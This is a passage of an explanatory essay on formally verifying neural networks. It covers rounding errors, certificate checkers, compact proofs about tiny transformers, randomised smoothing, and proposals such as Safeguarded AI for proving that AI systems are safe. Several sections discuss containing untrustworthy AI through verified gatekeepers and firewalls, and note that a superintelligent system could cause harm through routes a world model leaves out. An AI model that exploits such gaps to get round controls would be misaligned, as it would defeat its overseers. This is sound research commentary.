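where u is the largest relative error in one operation. In single precision, the usual format for these networks, u is 2^−24. For 3,072 products, the error is at most about 0.018% of the total of the absolute sizes. The bound uses absolute sizes because large numbers that cancel, such as 1000 and −1000, can leave a small answer with a large error.

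In a 16-bit format with u = 2^−11, the same formula gives about 350%, which is useless. Murray's certifier approves nothing at this precision. Jia and Rinard point out that some AI hardware uses lower-precision formats to save time.

Even in single precision, allowing for rounding reduces the share of test images certified by very different amounts. The share falls only from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digit network, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for the photograph network, or to 32.95% if measurements are taken from a double-precision run. The drop is larger for photographs because their inputs are large compared with the changes being certified, so the rounding allowances are large too.

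Other verifiers that account for a network's rounding often lose more verified accuracy. Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, part of a system called ERAN, using settings that undercounted GPUPoly's rounding errors. GPUPoly kept 99.6% of its exact-arithmetic verified accuracy on digits but only 1.3% on a handwriting task with 47 classes. Murray's certifier kept at least 98.3% on both when it used the measurements. The two tools define a small change differently, so comparing each with its own exact-arithmetic result is fairer than comparing their scores directly.

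Murray proved his theory in Rocq, but about 2,000 lines of unverified Python issue the certificates. He used AI tools to write both the proofs and the Python. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but nothing comparable checks the Python. Tobler and colleagues verified their code, but their theorem assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic. Combining the two approaches would require verified code that also implements Murray's allowances.

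Another remedy is to change the network. If every weight and intermediate value is a multiple of a fixed step, and no sum exceeds what the format can hold exactly, addition involves no rounding and the order of the additions doesn't matter. Jia and Rinard note that verification can then be both sound and complete for the network that runs. But such networks restrict the values that training can use, and researchers know less about training them to resist small changes to their inputs.

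### Certificates for a network verifier

The ordinary bugs need a different remedy. A network verifier, like a SAT solver, can produce a certificate that a simpler program checks. Isac and colleagues added this feature to the verifier Marabou in 2022, using Farkas' lemma.

The lemma guarantees that any set of linear inequalities with no solution has a certificate like those used for the linear programs in the Kepler proof. The certificate is a list of nonnegative multipliers, one for each inequality. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding them cancels the variables and leaves an obviously false statement.

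Take the small network used earlier to explain ACAS Xu verification, where the property was that the output y is less than 2.5. When both of its units are active, y = 2x₁, and x₁ is at most 1. A violation would therefore have to satisfy

$$x_1\le 1,\qquad -2x_1\le -2.5.$$

Multiplying the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 and adding the other one gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. So this case contains no violation, and its certificate consists of the multipliers 2 and 1. A full certificate records how the verifier split the problem into cases and lists the multipliers for each one. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and then does the multiplications and additions.

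A certificate can still be valid when its multipliers contain small rounding errors. If the verifier returns 1.9999 instead of 2, the sum becomes −0.0001x₁ ≤ −0.5001. The variable no longer cancels completely, but x₁ is at most 1, so the left side is at least −0.0001 and the inequality is still false. A checker that uses exact arithmetic can confirm this without relying on the verifier's calculations.

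Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates in the proof assistant Imandra and verified it there. A bug in Marabou's search therefore can't make the checker accept a false claim about the inequalities, but someone still has to check that the inequalities describe the network correctly. Zhou and colleagues add that the method works only for the verifier it was designed for, so it couldn't have exposed the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

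| Remedy | Networks tested | Cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier | Image networks with up to 12 hidden layers of at most 512 units | Tens of hours of preparation for the photograph network, then milliseconds per input | Rounding in the network |
| Murray's certifier | Similar networks, and one with five hidden layers of 1,024 units | Seconds to minutes of preparation, then 2 to 16 milliseconds per input, and fewer certificates | Unverified Python code, and hardware that departs from standard rounding |
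| Marabou's certificates with a verified checker | ACAS Xu networks with 300 units | A little extra time to produce the certificates, plus the time to check them | Rounding in the network, and the translation into inequalities |

### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that nobody can prove how a program will behave on a physical machine. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had attacked verification in the same journal nine years earlier, on the grounds that nobody would read and discuss proofs about programs. Fetzer shared their doubts but thought they had given the wrong reason. He held that even a perfect proof that everyone had read would be about the abstract program rather than the machine running it.

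A proof about a program starts from premises about what each instruction does. If the premises define an abstract machine, they are true by definition, but the conclusion applies only to that machine. Premises about a physical computer are empirical claims that observation could refute, so Fetzer concluded that a proof can never establish with certainty what a physical machine will do.

Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that Fetzer was attacking a caricature, since people who verify programs know that their proofs are about mathematical models. Many did know this, but others had been less careful. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be worked out from its text by deduction alone.

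The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful reply in 1989, pointing out that all applied mathematics has this gap between a model and the thing it describes. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold is about a model of the bridge, and the steel can be weaker than the model assumes, but the calculation is still worth doing. On this view, Fetzer was right about the logic but wrong to treat the gap as a special defect of program verification.

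The floating-point experiments support Fetzer's warning that a proof about a model may not apply to the machine. But most of the failures came from the verifiers' mathematical model, not from the hardware. The verifiers used exact arithmetic, when a model of floating-point arithmetic would have been more accurate. A processor that computes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 is following the floating-point standard, and anyone can deduce the result from that standard. Murray's theorem shows that a proof can use the more accurate model. The library that mishandled averages is even further from Fetzer's concern, since its results were wrong even for the network in exact arithmetic.

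The part of the gap that Fetzer had in mind is smaller, but it remains. Murray had to run tests to confirm that his computer followed the rounding rules his theorem assumes, because proof alone couldn't establish how its software and processor would behave. He also avoided TensorFlow, a popular program for running neural networks, because it replaces some extremely small numbers with 0, which those rules don't allow.

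A claim that a network is safe should specify how the network runs, because the networks built by Szász and his colleagues show that the same network can be safe on one computer and unsafe on another. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Whether a particular computer meets that description is still an empirical question, as Fetzer said, but testing whether a processor rounds correctly is far easier than testing a network on every possible input.

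## Small transformers and the proposal to prove AI systems safe

Language models are transformers, a different kind of network from those in ACAS Xu. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words. Nobody can define harmful text with a few inequalities, as engineers did for dangerous encounters between aircraft. Researchers have still proved how often some very small transformers give the right answer. Others have proposed proving that much more powerful AI systems will not cause serious harm.

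### A transformer that picks the largest number

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has roughly 15,000 times as many as each of these transformers.

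They set out to prove lower bounds on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that a model gets right. A bound of 95% allows the model to be wrong on up to 5% of inputs, whereas an ACAS Xu property must hold for every input in its region.

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of four numbers, few enough for a computer to check, and the result is the model's exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. For sequences of 20 numbers, this proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

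To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a network's method from its parameters. Each of these models has one attention head, a component that gives every number in the sequence a weight and passes on a weighted average of information about them. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of a 40. The head then copies the number with the most weight, which is nearly always the largest.

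The averaging makes a shorter proof possible. Suppose the sequence is 7, 50, 23, 12, and ignore the order of the first three numbers. (The last number matters separately because the head's weights are calculated from it.) Up to a positive factor, the lead of 50 over any given wrong answer is a sum A + a + b, where A comes from 50 and 12, a from 7, and b from 23. Replacing 23 with a second 7 changes the sum to A + 2a, and replacing 7 with a second 23 changes it to A + 2b. If both are positive, so is their average, A + a + b. A program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, whatever their length. To allow for order, the proof assumes the worst arrangement.

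Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of tokens. If a simpler sequence fails the check, the proof counts every sequence that depends on it as wrong, even though the model may get some of them right. Shorter, "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, the head gives almost no attention to numbers much smaller than the largest one, so the proof can assume the most harmful small number instead of checking each one.

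| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Accuracy proved | Operations, 20 numbers | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^148 | Too long to run |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^29 | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^24 | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^24 | 48.6% |

The trick in the last row deals with the same looseness that makes interval arithmetic give [−1, 1] for x − x. Suppose a score is f + g, where both parts depend on a number y. When y is 1, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. When y is 2, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. Adding the lowest values of f and g gives −1, but they occur at different values of y. Moving g's average for each y (10 or 0) into f makes f always 10 and leaves a remainder of at least −1 in g. The score is therefore at least 9, which is the true minimum.

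Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be stronger for models that fitted the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks. A wrong explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false, because the proof allows for everything the explanation leaves out.

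### Small errors and larger models

That allowance is also the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler table and make only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less computation, but then they had to assume that the four sets of errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

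A sum of 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01, shows how this happens. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1. If the signs are all the same, it is 100. A proof can't rely on the signs being random, because the weights are fixed numbers and their errors might all have the same sign. Multiplying out the matrices would give the actual total, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with many layers. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the guarantee.

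*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) claims to reach the scale of transformers pretrained on a large body of general data, by proving something much narrower. Researchers usually discover what an attention head does by studying individual inputs, and the method proves that such a finding holds for every input in a small region around the one they studied. In one example, two heads appear to do the same job perfectly and, judging by a standard measure, researchers would delete the less sensitive one. But when the input changes slightly, that head is the one whose attention shifts to follow the repeated token, so deleting it makes the model easier to fool. Such a proof is useful for understanding a component, but it does not come close to bounding how often the whole model is right.

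Another approach is to replace the network with a program. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. The proof applies to the extracted algorithm, so people get its full benefit only if they run that algorithm instead of the network. Programmers could have written the code for addition themselves, but nobody knows how to write a short program that does what a language model does.

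### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks too large for exact verifiers, because it only needs to run the network, not analyse it. But each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The method turns an image classifier into a new, smoothed one. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a bell curve to every colour value in each copy, and returns the network's most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. In its simplest form, it says that if p is more than 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a distance

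$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Φ(t) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

The proof is a worst-case argument. Changing the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The network gives the winning answer on some region that contains a share p of the original cloud. Of all such regions, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. After the move, this region still contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the cloud. That share is more than half if r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the winning answer keeps its majority in the worst case, and therefore for every network with the same p.

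Nobody knows p exactly, so a program estimates it by sampling. Suppose the network says "bus" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. If p were below 0.9931, this would happen less than once in a thousand times, since 0.9931^1000 is just under 0.001. We can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.25, the radius is

$$0.25\times\Phi^{-1}(0.9931)\approx 0.25\times 2.46\approx 0.62.$$

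If colour values run from 0 to 1, someone could change a single value by 0.62 without changing the answer. A standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if all of them changed equally, each could change by only about 0.0016, less than half of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

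The step from p to R is an ordinary theorem that holds for any network and covers infinitely many altered pictures, including any that an attacker might choose. But the value of p comes from an experiment. If a company issues 10,000 such certificates, up to about ten may rest on a value of p that is too high, and nobody can tell which. Reducing this risk takes little extra computation, since 2,000 unanimous copies would support the same value of p with a one in a million chance of error. As with the randomised test for primes, though, a reader has to trust that the noise was random and that nobody repeated the experiment until it gave a good result.

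A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the region around it in which the smoothed classifier is certain to give the same wrong answer. The mathematics is identical for right and wrong answers, and a formal proof that the answer stays the same across a region would have the same limitation.

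### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers want guarantees about what AI systems do to the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, as builders of critical infrastructure must. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

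Closed-loop verification of ACAS Xu is a small example. The equations of motion are the world model, the absence of collisions is the specification, and the proof has to cover the network and the aircraft together. For more complicated systems, Dalrymple and his coauthors expect the guarantee to be a probability. The world model must also allow for unknown probabilities. If engineers know only that a pump fails between once in 1,000 and once in 100 uses, a cautious proof has to assume the higher rate.

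Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), where AGI means an AI system with general abilities at least equal to a person's. "No matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible," they write. They imagine a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. In their proposal, the design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would all refuse any design without a proof of safety, and chips would not run AI programs that lacked a proof.

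The logic is correct, but a proof shows only that something is impossible in a mathematical model. Even a superintelligent system can't make 2,047 prime, but it might do harm in a way the model left out, and it would be good at finding such ways. The argument therefore works only if the model includes every route to the harm.

### Predicting the world and defining harm

Critics of these proposals point out that nobody has a suitable world model for most of the harms people fear. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, most of them far more complicated. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, compares demanding such a proof to asking for a thousand years of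 progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have well-tested models based on them. He is probably right about the laws, but knowing them doesn't make the calculation possible. Engineers usually make up for this with measurements and safety margins, which give good estimates but don't rule out every exception.

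Even a perfect model would need the starting state of the world as an input. In 2024 researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contains roughly 57,000 cells, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and his coauthors propose inferring the starting conditions from data, with a cautious allowance for what remains unknown. This would keep the proof valid, but an allowance wide enough to cover everything we don't know about the human body could make the bound useless, as worst-case errors did for a transformer with 8,300 parameters.

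Defining harm may be harder still. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone attaches the wrong caption, so a specification against misinformation can't be based only on whether each statement is true. It would also have to account for who reads the statement and what they do with it. Even harm between computers is hard to define. A series of normal requests from a program might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, so a proof that the program never damages other people's systems would have to cover the database too.

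Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), suggests comparing an AI system with doing nothing, so that the specification could limit how much more likely a harmful outcome becomes when the system acts. If a power grid has a 2% chance of a major blackout in a year without an AI controller, the specification might allow at most 2.1% with one. This avoids blaming the controller for blackouts it didn't cause, such as those caused by storms. Someone must still define a major blackout and decide that an extra 0.1 percentage points is acceptable. Doing nothing also isn't always a neutral baseline, since a medical device that does nothing may let the patient die.

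Ammann treats such decisions as partly political and wants research on how the people affected could take part in them. People still have to make these choices themselves, but a proof requires them to write the choices down, so that others can object.

Some specifications avoid defining harm. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and proving that its software does so is quite feasible. Safety would then depend on the people who approve the list, and the machine would be useless for most new research.

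### Verifying what surrounds the model

The most convincing reply to the critics is to make smaller claims. NASA engineers used a formal verification tool on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked the design for internal errors, but nobody claimed this proved the rover would land safely. The result was still valuable because design errors can cause missions to fail.

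Similarly, Omohundro says his main aim is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI systems. This requires proofs about software, cryptography and hardware, which people can design from the start to be easy to verify. Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, which can be as opaque and untrustworthy as Claude's search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was to the people who ran the checkers. If the system submits a program with a proof that the program meets a specification, a small trusted checker accepts or rejects it.

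There is good evidence that this can work for software. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, put formally verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The components included seL4, an existing operating-system kernel. Ammann reports that they held up when teams of experts repeatedly attacked the systems. However, the protection covers only verified systems. An AI system could still use a computer without this protection, or persuade someone to do something dangerous.

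Verification on this scale used to be too expensive, but AI systems have changed that, as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the verified compression program lean-zip show. AI systems can also search for certificates about physical systems. To prove that a controller always brings a machine back to rest, for example, engineers look for a quantity, like energy, that falls at every step. If the controller halves the error x each time, one line of algebra confirms that x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. For a complicated machine, finding such a quantity by hand may be hopeless, but an AI system can train a neural network to represent one, and a verifier can then check it.

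This progress speeds up only one of the proposal's three components. Proof writing gets instant, reliable feedback because a checker accepts or rejects each attempt. Nothing gives similar feedback on whether a world model includes every important way for something to go wrong, or whether a specification captures what people mean by harm. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, what people must trust will shrink to the specifications and the assumptions around them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. That seems right, since securing a power station against an AI system doesn't make that system less dangerous elsewhere.

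### What the British programme has delivered

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann succeeded him. The programme began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

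The programme has since changed course several times. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled a phase that would have developed specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to learn most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools that those models could use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids.

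ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, says the plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong. By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, and in its 2026 funding call ARIA asked some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

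The most concrete result on the main page comes from a team working on the supply of medicines, which interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of their supply chains, and began testing possible uses with companies. The page doesn't describe any AI system in everyday use that has a quantitative safety guarantee. The results so far are modest compared with the hopes of 2024, though much of the money went into tools meant for others to build on. The shift to cybersecurity also makes success more likely. Although engineers couldn't prove that an AI system will send only harmless messages, they can write down a firewall's specification and could prove that it passes only permitted messages.
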